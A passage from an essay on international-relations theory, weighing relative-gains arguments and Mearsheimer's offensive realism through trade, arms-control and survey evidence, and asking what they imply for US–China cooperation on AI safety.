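Snidal argues that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less when more than two states matter, but frontier AI is largely a two-state contest, led by American and Chinese companies. If more than half of Washington's worry about AI is about China, the existence of other countries does little to make Washington accept an agreement that would give China twice as much as the United States.

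Further from the frontier, more actors are involved, because anyone can adapt the open-weight (downloadable) models that Chinese companies release. A safety method that China builds into such a model may soon benefit users in India, Brazil and the United States, which would narrow the gap between China's gain and theirs. These models also give smaller states and private groups abilities that they could not have developed alone. As Washington worries more about those actors, China accounts for a smaller share of its concern.

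Other countries also control technology that both rivals need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest details. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have influence over the race, but neither is a competitor in Snidal's sense, because neither could use a lead in AI to threaten the United States or China.

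Third countries can make it harder for the United States and China to agree to slow their AI development. Snidal's argument works when both partners gain on the outsiders. If the two countries each gave up 10 by slowing down, any country that carried on would instead gain 10 on both of them. A third country far behind might not matter for years, but one that could start from a recent open-weight model would have less catching up to do.

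## Evidence that states turn down gains that favour a rival

A clean test of the relative-gains argument needs a case in which a government turned down an agreement that would have benefited both sides, because its rival would have gained more. Such cases are hard to find because governments seldom publish estimates of what a rival would gain, and diplomats rarely propose agreements they expect the other side to reject. Most of the research is about trade, where the records are better.

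### Trade disputes between allies

Grieco tested his theory on the Tokyo Round, a series of world trade talks that ended in 1979. Besides cutting tariffs, governments signed six codes on non-tariff barriers, which are rules other than tariffs that keep out imports. For example, a country might insist that electrical goods pass a safety test that only its own laboratories offer. One code aimed to stop governments from using technical standards this way, according to a World Bank summary of the talks. Others covered subsidies, government purchasing and how customs officers value goods.

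In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco examined how the United States and the European Community applied the codes and tried to extend them between 1980 and 1987. The same governments had negotiated all six in the same forum and expected to go on trading for decades. Institutionalists think such conditions favour cooperation, so by their theory all six codes should have done fairly well. The code on customs valuation worked reasonably smoothly, but those on subsidies and government purchasing ran into trouble. Grieco concluded that the Europeans had held back on government purchasing and technical standards because they expected American firms to gain more, and that fear of cheating explained the pattern less well.

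Comparing six codes with the same parties is a good design, but it is doubtful that concern about relative gains was the motive. Western Europe depended on American troops to defend it, and it is hard to see how Washington could have used extra sales of telephone exchanges to threaten it. European governments also had their own manufacturers to protect, and might have resisted opening the market to anyone. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review of Grieco's book and one other, Milner (1992) criticised research on cooperation for "a remarkable neglect of domestic politics".

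Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined American policy towards Japan, also an ally, in three industries at the end of the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in advanced technology. He found that officials worried about relative gains in all three industries, but that this affected policy on fighter aircraft and satellites more than on high-definition television. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote his conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the policy process. This is weaker than claiming that relative gains decided the policies.

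The aircraft case is the most useful. In 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, the FS-X, from the American F-16. Members of Congress objected that Japan would learn enough to compete with American aircraft makers. The new Bush administration reopened the deal in 1989, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies and withheld some of the flight-control software. The project went ahead, so Washington changed how the gains were split rather than refusing them, much as Grieco's formula would predict. But an aerospace lobby would also have asked for a guaranteed share of the work. The withheld software is better evidence of concern about Japan's gain, because withholding it created few American jobs.

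Washington threatened trade sanctions until Japan agreed in 1990 to let foreign companies compete for most government satellite orders. This was a demand for more trade, which a government that cared only about its absolute gain could also have made.

American electronics companies asked for more than a billion dollars in federal help to catch up with Japan in television technology. In a chapter on the subject, Rhonda Crane presented the choice of a television standard as a chance to "secure a technology base for the future" and warned that a poor choice might harm national security. The administration turned the companies down, largely because it disliked industrial planning. American firms then developed digital systems that made Japan's analogue one obsolete, and in 1993 Cynthia Beltz of the American Enterprise Institute used the episode to argue that governments plan such markets badly.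 The case shows that officials can worry about a rival's gain and still do little about it, but it is a poor test of the theory because no joint agreement was on offer.

### Trade between enemies

If states refuse gains that favour a rival, they should be most likely to do so when they expect to fight it. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, looked at Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains had mattered little in either case. Liberman also argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the evidence for relative-gains seeking because they failed to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to make it richer. This is a serious problem for the studies of Europe and Japan above.

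Cutting off trade can also make a rival more dangerous. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, when it froze Japanese assets and the oil stopped. Japan's leaders decided to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and to attack Pearl Harbor. A government that foresaw such a reaction might keep trading with a rival even if it worried a great deal about the rival's gains.

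Both of Liberman's cases come from periods with several great powers, and he limits his conclusion to such periods. When there are many powers, a state that cuts trade with a rival may lose the business to another power. That makes the cases a weaker guide to frontier AI, where two countries dominate. The fact that trade continued also doesn't prove it was safe. Britain and the United States ended up at war with the countries they had been trading with, and some of their leaders may have misjudged the danger.

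*Sleeping with the Enemy* examined trade between seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that war between them had no significant effect on it in most cases. This is some evidence against a theory that predicts at least one side will stop trading. But with only seven pairs, a real effect could easily be statistically insignificant, and total trade can remain steady even if governments ban the goods that matter most on the battlefield.

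*Trade in War* argues that governments at war decide product by product whether to ban trade with the enemy. They ban a product only if the enemy could quickly turn the gains from trading it into military strength and the ban would lose little revenue at home. Ammunition would usually be banned, but a government might let its dye-makers go on selling to enemy textile mills, because the mills' profits would take years to become weapons. Slow gains may come too late to matter in a war, which is expected to end, but this is less true of a peacetime rivalry.

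Some of the evidence on trade favours the realists. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993) found freer trade within military alliances than across them, as one would expect if governments cared who gained. But allies tend to have much else in common, including politics and often geography, which could explain part of the pattern.

### Arms limits in the Cold War

Arms control is a harder test for cooperation than trade, because weapons are already military power, while gains from trade must be converted into it. Washington and Moscow still signed a series of treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and American officials encouraged the Soviets to fit their weapons with locks against unauthorised use. They should have agreed on very little if fear of a rival's larger gain regularly prevented agreement.

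The US and Soviet nuclear forces differed in size and composition, so negotiators had to decide what would count as a fair limit. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, reached during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they froze the number of long-range missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
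| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either side could put more launchers on submarines if it scrapped older ones. The Soviet Union had 648 more launchers, but the agreement did not cover bombers, and the Americans had about three times as many of those. It also did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the Americans had more than twice as many warheads overall.

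The Soviets were still building launchers, while the Americans had no plans to add any during those five years. If the Soviets had kept adding 200 a year, the gap would have grown by 1,000, to 1,648. Compared with that outcome, the United States may have gained more from SALT I than the Soviets did, even though the agreement left it with fewer launchers. Comparing only the ceilings would suggest that the Soviets gained more and that SALT I clearly refutes Grieco.

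Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and in 1974 the two countries' leaders agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, both sides eliminated one class of missile, so the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. Concern about relative position influenced the terms of these agreements but did not prevent them.

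The treaties are evidence against Grieco's stricter rule, under which a state stays out whenever its partner gains more. They fit Powell's version better, because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so a few hundred extra launchers would not have made war worthwhile. The treaties are much weaker evidence that rivals will accept limits on a technology that might give one of them a decisive advantage. SALT I put almost no limits on missile accuracy, which both countries went on improving, and in the 1980s Washington repeatedly turned down Soviet proposals to limit navies, where it was ahead. That refusal looks like a good example of a state protecting its lead, but the Americans may also have seen no benefit to themselves in the proposals, in which case there was no gain to refuse.

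### Survey experiments on trade

In an experiment, researchers can vary who gains while holding everything else constant, which they can't do with historical cases. The subjects have to be ordinary citizens, who don't negotiate treaties but may influence the people who do.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans about a trade policy. They told one group that it would create jobs in the United States and destroy jobs in the partner country, and another that it would create jobs in both. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in the first group and 2.74 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents cared far more about American jobs than about jobs in the partner country. In a third group, which was told that the United States would lose jobs and the partner would gain them, only 22% favoured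 a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad.

The averages combine groups with opposite preferences. Respondents who scored above the median for "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy between groups, liked the policy more when the partner lost jobs, while those below the median liked it more when both countries gained. The half of the sample who thought that trade helps one country at another's expense also preferred the partner to lose.

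The United States gained the same amount under both policies, though, so anyone who wanted the partner to lose could choose that without giving up any American gain. The relative-gains argument is about states that give up something of their own. Yeung and Quek raise a different objection, that a partner's loss improves America's relative position but also hurts people, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

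Their own experiment separates the two. In August 2018, during the US–China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some respondents considered removing limits on imports, which would benefit citizens of both countries. Half of these also learned that the foreigners would gain significantly more. Other respondents considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the foreigners, and some of them learned that the foreigners would lose more than Americans gained. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 6, with 3 as the midpoint.

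| Policy and partner | Without the extra information | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, China gains more | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Both gain, Country X gains more | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| China loses more than Americans gain | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Country X loses more than Americans gain | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

Support fell clearly when China stood to gain more. It fell less when Country X did, and that smaller fall could be chance (p = 0.08). The difference between the two falls is about 0.42, with a standard error of roughly 0.26, so it could also be chance. The experiment therefore only suggests that people mind a larger gain more when it goes to China.

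Even after the fall, average support for the deal with China was 3.69, above the midpoint. In Grieco's terms, these Americans had a k above zero, but for most of them it was too low to make them refuse. They also disliked hurting people, including the Chinese. When the foreigners' losses were larger, mentions of retaliation did not increase, and the share of respondents who cited concern for others to explain their view rose by 16 percentage points for China, the reverse of what Gowa's "negative altruism" would predict.

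The experiment may understate the concern realists have in mind, because it described gains in citizens' welfare and did not mention military power. Also, the comparison group was not told that the gains were equal, so some of its members may already have assumed that China would gain more.

Yeung and Quek also describe two older experiments. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) varied the split of the gains, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. David Rousseau (2002) asked students and members of the Virginia public about a deal that would bring small gains to the United States and large ones to another country. They were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands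 of nuclear weapons, so respondents were probably thinking of economic competition at least as much as of security. Liberman accused earlier researchers of missing this distinction between economic competition and security.

### Surveys about AI

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some also read a short article. One version argued for staying ahead of China, and two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

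On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Many saw no contradiction between them, and the correlation between the answers was only −0.05. One of the two warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but the articles otherwise had little effect. The public seems willing to accept some relative loss in return for safety, at least when the loss is vague. However, the survey is old, and respondents were not told how much China would gain.

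More recently, pollsters have asked about the trade-off more directly, without an experiment. Change Research surveyed 2,702 American voters in April 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A Politico poll in September, which Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, had a less clear result. 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. The results may differ because stricter rules sound like a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

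People's stated views on China may also differ from their behaviour. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for keeping an edge over China, but notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public opinion in seven countries, using an experiment in which respondents chose between policies with randomly varied features. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Perhaps people in the two leading countries fear conceding something to the other. But they may also think that a country with most of the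 important companies can regulate them by itself, while Brazil or South Africa cannot.

### Fear, lobbying or hard bargaining

Suppose again that an agreement would bring one state 25 and its partner 60, and the state turns it down. A k above 0.71 would explain the refusal, but a state that does not care what its partner gets (k = 0) might also refuse. It may think that holding out for a year would lose it 5 but give it an even chance of getting 40 instead of 25. It would then expect 32.5 − 5 = 27.5 from waiting, which is more than the 25 on offer. Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long future makes such bargaining harder, because each side will have to live with its share for longer.

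Lobbying is another possibility. The 25 is a national total, and an industry that expects to lose 10 may have more influence than the millions of people who would each gain a little. It also has a strong incentive to describe its losses as a danger to the nation. The American government demanded a larger share of Japan's car market for American carmakers, although they had hardly tried to win it. The Cato Institute, which favours free trade, observed that until two years earlier they had not even offered right-hand-drive cars there.

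Offering a more equal split does not show whether a government turned down a deal out of fear or to bargain for a larger share, because it would welcome the offer in either case. Other changes are more informative.

| Change in the situation | Fear of the rival | Lobbying | Hard bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is an ally on the same terms | More likely to accept | Little change | Little change |
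| The partner makes a believable final offer on the same terms | Still refuses | Still refuses | Accepts |
| The government can compensate the industry that would lose | Still refuses | Accepts | Little change |
| The partner's gain turns out to have no military use | More likely to accept | Little change | Little change |

These predictions separate the three motives more neatly than real cases do, since a government may have all of them at once. In the FS-X dispute, for instance, members of Congress could worry about both Japan's technology and jobs in their districts without having to decide which mattered more.

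A government's own papers can help explain why it refused, especially if they show that officials estimated the rival's gain before any company complained. Public statements are much less reliable, because national security is a more respectable reason for refusing than a favour to an industry. Lobbying by the affected company is an unlikely explanation when a government hurts a powerful industry of its own to limit a rival, as the United States did when it restricted chip sales to China over Nvidia's objections. Even then, it remains unclear whether officials feared an attack, a loss of bargaining power or simply a stronger commercial competitor.

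## Offensive realism and its prediction about China

The relative-gains argument deals with one agreement at a time. Offensive realism is a broader theory that great powers will compete for power even if none of them wants a war. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) and wrote a new final chapter about China for the 2014 edition.

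### From survival to the pursuit of power

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions:

1. States are the main actors in world politics, and no authority stands above them (anarchy).
2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, least of all its future ones.
4. Survival is a state's most important goal. It includes keeping both its territory and the freedom to make its own policy.
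5. States are rational, in the sense that they are reasonably good at choosing strategies that help them survive.

Mearsheimer (1994) pointed out in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that none of these makes a state aggressive by itself, and that wanting to survive is a defensive aim. Aggression comes from their combination. A state knows that others could attack it and cannot rule out that they will want to, so it fears them. If they do attack, it has no one to turn to for help, which Mearsheimer calls the "9-1-1 problem" after the American emergency number. It must therefore look after itself and treat its alliances as temporary. Few governments would attack a much stronger country, so the strongest state is the safest. The state therefore looks for chances to gain power and tries to stop its rivals from gaining any.

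Mearsheimer thinks this fear never becomes trivial, even among friends. When Germany reunified, Britain and France immediately began to worry about it, although they had been its allies for almost forty-five years. This is fair evidence that states fear even their allies, but weaker evidence of how they act on that fear, since France responded mainly by tying Germany more closely into European institutions.

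Defensive realists such as Waltz accept most of the same assumptions but expect a state to stop seeking power once it has enough to be safe, because seeking more would unite other states against it. Mearsheimer replies that no government can be sure how much power is enough, especially for decades ahead.

### Why China would seek to dominate Asia

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer argues that no state can dominate the whole world, because armies are hard to send and supply across oceans and nationalism makes a hostile country very hard to occupy. The most a great power can realistically achieve is regional hegemony, where no other state in its region can seriously challenge it. Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) define a regional hegemon more strictly, as a state that could easily win a conventional war against any state or likely coalition in its region, even if outside powers helped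 its opponents.

According to Mearsheimer, only the United States has become a regional hegemon in modern times. It expanded across North America, tried to conquer Canada in 1812, and by the end of the nineteenth century had pushed the European powers to the margins of the Western Hemisphere. It then helped defeat Germany twice and Japan once, and worked to contain the Soviet Union, so that no other country could dominate Europe or Asia. A regional hegemon wants to be the only one because a country with no serious enemies nearby can send its forces elsewhere, as the United States does.

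Mearsheimer predicts by analogy that if China keeps growing, it will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Americas. He expects it to become so much stronger than India, Japan and Russia that it can tell other Asian states what they may not do, as President Kennedy told Cuba and the Soviet Union in 1962 that he would not accept nuclear weapons in Cuba. He doesn't expect China to conquer its neighbours, because it is already huge. But he does expect it to push American forces out of the region, starting with the waters inside the "first island chain", which runs through Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. He predicts that the United States will resist and that most of China's neighbours will join it.

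He saw early signs of this in July 2010, when Chinese protests led the Obama administration to move a naval exercise from the Yellow Sea to the Sea of Japan. But the aircraft carrier at the centre of the dispute exercised in the Yellow Sea that November, after North Korea shelled a South Korean island.

Mearsheimer made this prediction before the current rivalry began. In a debate with Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, Mearsheimer (2004) wrote that "China cannot rise peacefully." Brzezinski answered that Chinese leaders seemed to understand that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile. Mearsheimer blames neither country, because he thinks two states this powerful would end up fearing each other whoever governed them.

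### What the theory implies for cooperation

Mearsheimer wrote in 1994 that rival states frequently cooperate, but that cooperation is sometimes difficult to achieve and always difficult to sustain. He attributed the difficulty to concern about relative gains and fear of cheating. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters, because new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheater to win a war before the other side recovers.

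He is less clear about which deals can succeed. He says that each state must do "better, or at least no worse" than its partner, which is close to the stricter rule that Lieshout criticised in Grieco. He also says that rivals can strike deals that "roughly reflect the distribution of power", and gives Cold War arms control as an example. These two standards can conflict. Suppose the United States has 600 units of power and China has 400. If an agreement adds 60 units for the United States and 40 for China, the ratio stays at three to two, but China gains 20 less than its partner. If each gains 50, neither does worse than the other, but the ratio falls to about 1.44 to one. A negotiator would need to know which standard Washington and Beijing cared about, and could not tell from the theory.

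More recently he has allowed that states may cooperate for mutual benefit where their survival is not at stake, as in trade, according to *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of reading notes from MIT Seminar XXI. An agreement can also work well without ending the rivalry behind it. The European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 and then went to war.

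So the theory gives us reason to expect Washington and Beijing to remain suspicious of each other and to bargain hard over anything that affects their relative power. It does not rule out particular agreements on AI and, like Waltz's theory, cannot predict them, so a single success or failure would be weak evidence for or against the theory. Karkour (2026) makes the related complaint in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory* that Mearsheimer sets limits on what states can do but gives policymakers little guidance on how to deal with the consequences.

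### What Mearsheimer has said about AI

Mearsheimer discussed AI with the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, while visiting China in October 2024. *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024) contains part of the interview. The interviewers asked whether AI or other new technologies could change the "tragedy of great power politics". He thought not, because AI would not end anarchy or stop powerful states from sometimes having bad intentions. "As long as you don't have a higher authority, AI doesn't matter," he said. He added that AI could significantly influence how states compete, as nuclear weapons had done.

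He was answering a question about rivalry in general. In the published part he does not mention AI safety agreements, loss of control or limits on development, so the interview does not show that he thinks such agreements are impossible. The comparison with nuclear weapons may even suggest that they are possible, since he uses Cold War arms control as an example of cooperation between rivals.

AI might also matter more to Mearsheimer's theory than he allowed. He rules out global hegemony because of oceans and nationalism, but a technology could in principle weaken both obstacles. If sole control of a superintelligent system let a state get round nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, the same system might help it to defeat distant countries and police them afterwards. This is speculative, but AI could end anarchy in this way by making one state the higher authority that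 Mearsheimer says is missing, though other states would be unlikely to welcome it.

### Is a bid for hegemony worth the risk?

In *Addressing the China Challenge*, the classical realist Jonathan Kirshner (2023) finds each of Mearsheimer's assumptions reasonable but argues that the conclusion does not follow from them. He shares other realists' pessimism but thinks that ambition, pride and political choice matter as well as the balance of power. His main objection is that trying to become a hegemon is among the few things that can destroy a great power, even though being one may be safe. On Mearsheimer's own list of attempts, the United States succeeded, while Napoleonic France, Germany (twice), Japan and the Soviet Union failed. The United States had weak neighbours and two oceans, whereas China has strong neighbours, several of which have nuclear weapons or could build them quickly.

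Whether a state should bid for hegemony depends heavily on how much a failed bid would harm it. As an invented example, suppose a great power has a 95% chance of surviving the next fifty years if it leaves things as they are, and would have a 99% chance as a regional hegemon. The table shows how likely a bid must be to succeed before it makes the state safer.

| Chance of surviving a failed bid | Chance of success needed |
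|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 94% | 20% |

One success in six attempts is about 17%, which is too low even for the last row. A state that cared only about survival should therefore not seek hegemony unless it was already in much more danger.

Mearsheimer can reasonably reply that a bid for hegemony need not involve war. The China he describes in 2014 grows richer, arms itself and puts pressure on its neighbours, and it can ease off if they resist too strongly. Failure would then do it little harm, and the historical record, which consists largely of attempts at conquest, would be a poor guide. Kirshner's criticism is strong against a military bid for hegemony but much weaker against a gradual one.

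But this reply makes the prediction less distinctive, because most theories predict that a rising power will behave like that. Kirshner expects it too, and worries that China's neighbours will come to defer to it politically, but he attributes this behaviour to an appetite for power and status, while Mearsheimer attributes it to fear. The cause matters to a negotiator because, if China is acting out of ambition, its leaders have some choice about how far to go, and American policy can influence them.

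Kirshner also asks why the United States should mind if China dominates Asia. If regional hegemony makes a country almost impossible to conquer, as Mearsheimer says, then Americans are safe whoever dominates Asia. Mearsheimer and Joshua Byun, a political scientist at Boston College, answered this in a talk in May 2026. They argued that a China with no rivals nearby would have forces to spare. It could station them in Latin America, build up a hostile state there or support insurgents, and it might restrict American trade with Asia. France tried to set up a friendly government in Mexico during the American Civil War, and it withdrew partly because it had to worry about Prussia's rise.

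The example shows that distant powers will take advantage of a distracted United States. It is less convincing as evidence of a threat to survival, since the country survived without nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer and Byun call the threat "existential" because they apply the word to anything that makes it systematically harder to protect American territory, political independence or prosperity. Few specialists seem to agree with them. Byun reports that fourteen realist experts discussed the question at a workshop in January 2024, and all except Mearsheimer and Byun thought another regional hegemon would be at most a moderate threat.

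### Intentions, survival and foresight

The political scientist Norbert Slenzok attacks the theory's assumptions in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (2025). He argues that Mearsheimer slides from saying that intentions are uncertain, which is true, to treating them as unknowable. Businesses profit by guessing correctly what customers will want, and governments make similar guesses about each other. Mearsheimer also assumes that rational states consider what other states prefer. It is hard to see how states could plan a strategy without being able to do that, and if they can, a peaceful state has some hope of showing that it is peaceful.

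Mearsheimer's argument that uncertainty leads to constant rivalry also requires that states must assume the worst about their rivals. Slenzok takes this point from Shiping Tang, a Chinese political scientist who calls this requirement the theory's unstated sixth assumption.

One of Slenzok's examples is that Canadians know, though not for certain, that the United States will not invade them any time soon. The example has been weaker since President Trump began to talk about making Canada the fifty-first state, and that talk gives some support to Mearsheimer, who stresses that intentions can change quickly. Even small risks add up. If a friendly government has a 2% chance each year of being replaced by a hostile one, the chance of this happening at least once in thirty years is about 45%. That risk is a good reason for a state to keep an army, but a weaker reason to refuse every agreement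 that helps the other side.

Slenzok's objection about survival is the most damaging. States want security, but they also want schools, hospitals and economic growth, and extra security is worth less to a country that already has plenty. Mearsheimer's conclusion therefore depends on great powers valuing security far above everything else, however safe they are. In Grieco's terms, Mearsheimer has to assume a high k even for countries that would be almost impossible to conquer. If the United States is as secure as it looks, a deal that made it much richer, or much less likely to suffer an AI disaster, could easily be worth accepting a somewhat stronger China.

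Slenzok also asks whose survival is at stake, since leaders often outlive the wars they lose and tend to worry more about rivals at home. He thinks Mearsheimer has to assume that leaders are devoted patriots. Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato have argued that people belong to nations that exist for their own sake, so a state will not merge with another as a firm might. The interests of leaders and state may also be closer in China than in a democracy, because the Communist Party closely identifies its rule with the country's independence.

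As for rationality, the theory works only if leaders plan decades ahead against remote dangers, such as Chinese missiles in Mexico. Tang noticed that Mearsheimer's states look very far ahead when they prepare for conflict but hardly at all when they consider cooperation. Mearsheimer could reply that future gains are worthless to a state that has lost its independence, but this does not justify ignoring the long-term benefits of preventing an AI disaster, which could also deprive a state of its future.

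Slenzok admits that some of his case depends on disputed economic ideas, particularly about how badly governments serve the public. The point about the diminishing value of security does not depend on them.

### What China wants

Mearsheimer said in 2014 that his prediction applied to a future China roughly comparable to the United States in economic and military power. He now thinks China has more or less reached that level. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, in India's World, summarises a 2026 article in which he describes China as a great power since about 2017 and a close second to the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent 314 billion dollars on its armed forces in 2024, about a third of the American figure, but China can concentrate its forces close to home.

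Rush Doshi made the best-known case that China has large ambitions in *The Long Game* (2021), before working on China policy in the Biden White House. He used decades of Communist Party documents and speeches to argue that Chinese leaders set out to weaken American influence quietly after the Soviet collapse, began to build their own order in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended their ambitions to the rest of the world from about 2016. Mearsheimer would predict that China's ambitions would grow with its strength, although Doshi gives the party's nationalism a larger role than offensive realism allows.

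China's conduct at sea fits this account. It claims most of the South China Sea, has built artificial islands with runways in it, and in 2016 rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims. In March 2024 its coast guard fired water cannon at a Philippine supply boat, injuring several crew members. Xi Jinping told a summit in 2014 that "it is for the people of Asia to run the affairs of Asia", which sounds much like the Monroe Doctrine. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* adds that China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and that its present forces suit aims beyond survival. That supports the claim that China is ambitious, but it poses a problem for Mearsheimer, who says the ambition comes from the wish to survive.

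Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *What Does China Want?* They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with stability at home than with expansion, and that its aims are limited, long-standing and mostly about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. They base this on 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, in which they studied how officials use phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". Johnston's *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003) also found signs that China accepted the existing order, but China was much weaker then and had less choice.

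Other scholars soon objected to the method. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, pointed out that the data show what China says it wants, and that even the beliefs a government promotes at home may not be its own. In the same exchange (*Correspondence*, 2026, by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting words can miss important evidence, because Beijing often attacks the United States in euphemisms, without naming it. Other objections in the exchange are that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, whatever its long-term goals, and that the article pays too little attention to China's clashes with its neighbours.

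These objections are fair, and some of them apply to Doshi's book as well, though documents written for party officials are harder to dismiss as propaganda. But limited aims and a bid for hegemony can look alike. Everyone's list of Chinese aims includes Taiwan, and a government that wanted only Taiwan would still build a large navy and try to keep American forces away. We therefore cannot infer much from China's behaviour in the Taiwan Strait about what it would want next.

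Cases in which China has no territorial claim are more useful. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China restricted tourism and put pressure on South Korean businesses in 2017. China was trying to tell a neighbour which weapons it could have on its own soil, much as Mearsheimer had predicted. But Beijing said that the system's radar could see into China, which is a defensive complaint, and South Korea kept the system.

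The rest of his prediction has a mixed record. Washington has resisted China's rise, as he said it would. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to about 2% of GDP, and the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023. But he also expected Russia to help contain China, and Russia has moved closer to Beijing instead. Mearsheimer calls this an anomaly and attributes it to NATO's expansion. It is a large exception, given that Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country.

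American resistance is also imperfect evidence, because some American officials accept the argument. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had written with Robert Kaplan that it was natural for China to pursue hegemony in Asia and that the United States must not allow it. If officials contain China because they accept the theory, the theory will seem to have predicted well. Scobell and He warn in *Half right, all wrong* that judging a rival by its capabilities while ignoring its intentions encourages both sides to assume the worst.

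### How Chinese scholars receive the theory

Mearsheimer is popular in China. He told the Global Times that Americans had treated him as a dinosaur after the Cold War, while most of the Chinese he met from 2003 onwards were interested in what he had to say. In October 2024 he drew large audiences at leading universities and debated with Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University. RSIS's *John Mearsheimer in China* (2024) suggests that he is popular partly because his theory suits a national history that emphasises invasion and humiliation by foreign powers, and partly because many Chinese readers admire him for saying openly that the United States wants to contain their country. It adds that the government tacitly encourages his popularity because it finds his criticism of American policy useful.

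His readers can accept that Washington will try to contain China without accepting that China wants to dominate Asia. Da Wei, also of Tsinghua, quoted by Kuo (2025) in *What Does China Want?*, doubts that China is eager or able to replace the United States as the world's leading country. According to RSIS, other critics worry that Chinese scholars depend too much on Western theories and want them to develop their own. Tang's criticism is more fundamental, since he disputes the theory's reasoning.

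Accepting only part of offensive realism could make cooperation harder than accepting all or none of it. A Chinese official who believed that American hostility was inevitable but China's own aims were harmless would see little point in offering reassurance or trusting Washington's.

### Would a China that seeks hegemony want AI it can control?

Mearsheimer's premises imply that China would want AI it can control. His definition of survival includes a state's freedom to make its own policy, and an AI system that nobody could stop or correct would threaten that freedom. Such a system would also be of little use for dominating Asia, because China could not count on it to follow orders. A China that cared only about stability at home would want obedient AI just as much, so this conclusion does not depend on whether Doshi or Kang and colleagues are right.

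The common interest in controlling one's own AI is fairly narrow, though. Beijing would also have some reason to hope that American companies kept control of theirs. But if the methods those companies used also made American weapons more reliable, a China that sought hegemony would mind more than one that did not.

A government can also want controllable AI and still take large risks with it. Suppose moving fast adds 5 percentage points to China's risk of losing control of its AI, but cuts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage from 20% to 10%. If China's leaders think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will move fast. If the added risk were 15 points instead, they should slow down even if the Americans do not. Leaders who assume the worst about Washington will estimate a higher chance of American domination, and so accept more risk from their own systems. Mearsheimer's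 assumptions are little help in comparing the two dangers, because they cover what states may do to one another, not what an AI system might do after escaping control.

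## Realists who expect rivals to cooperate

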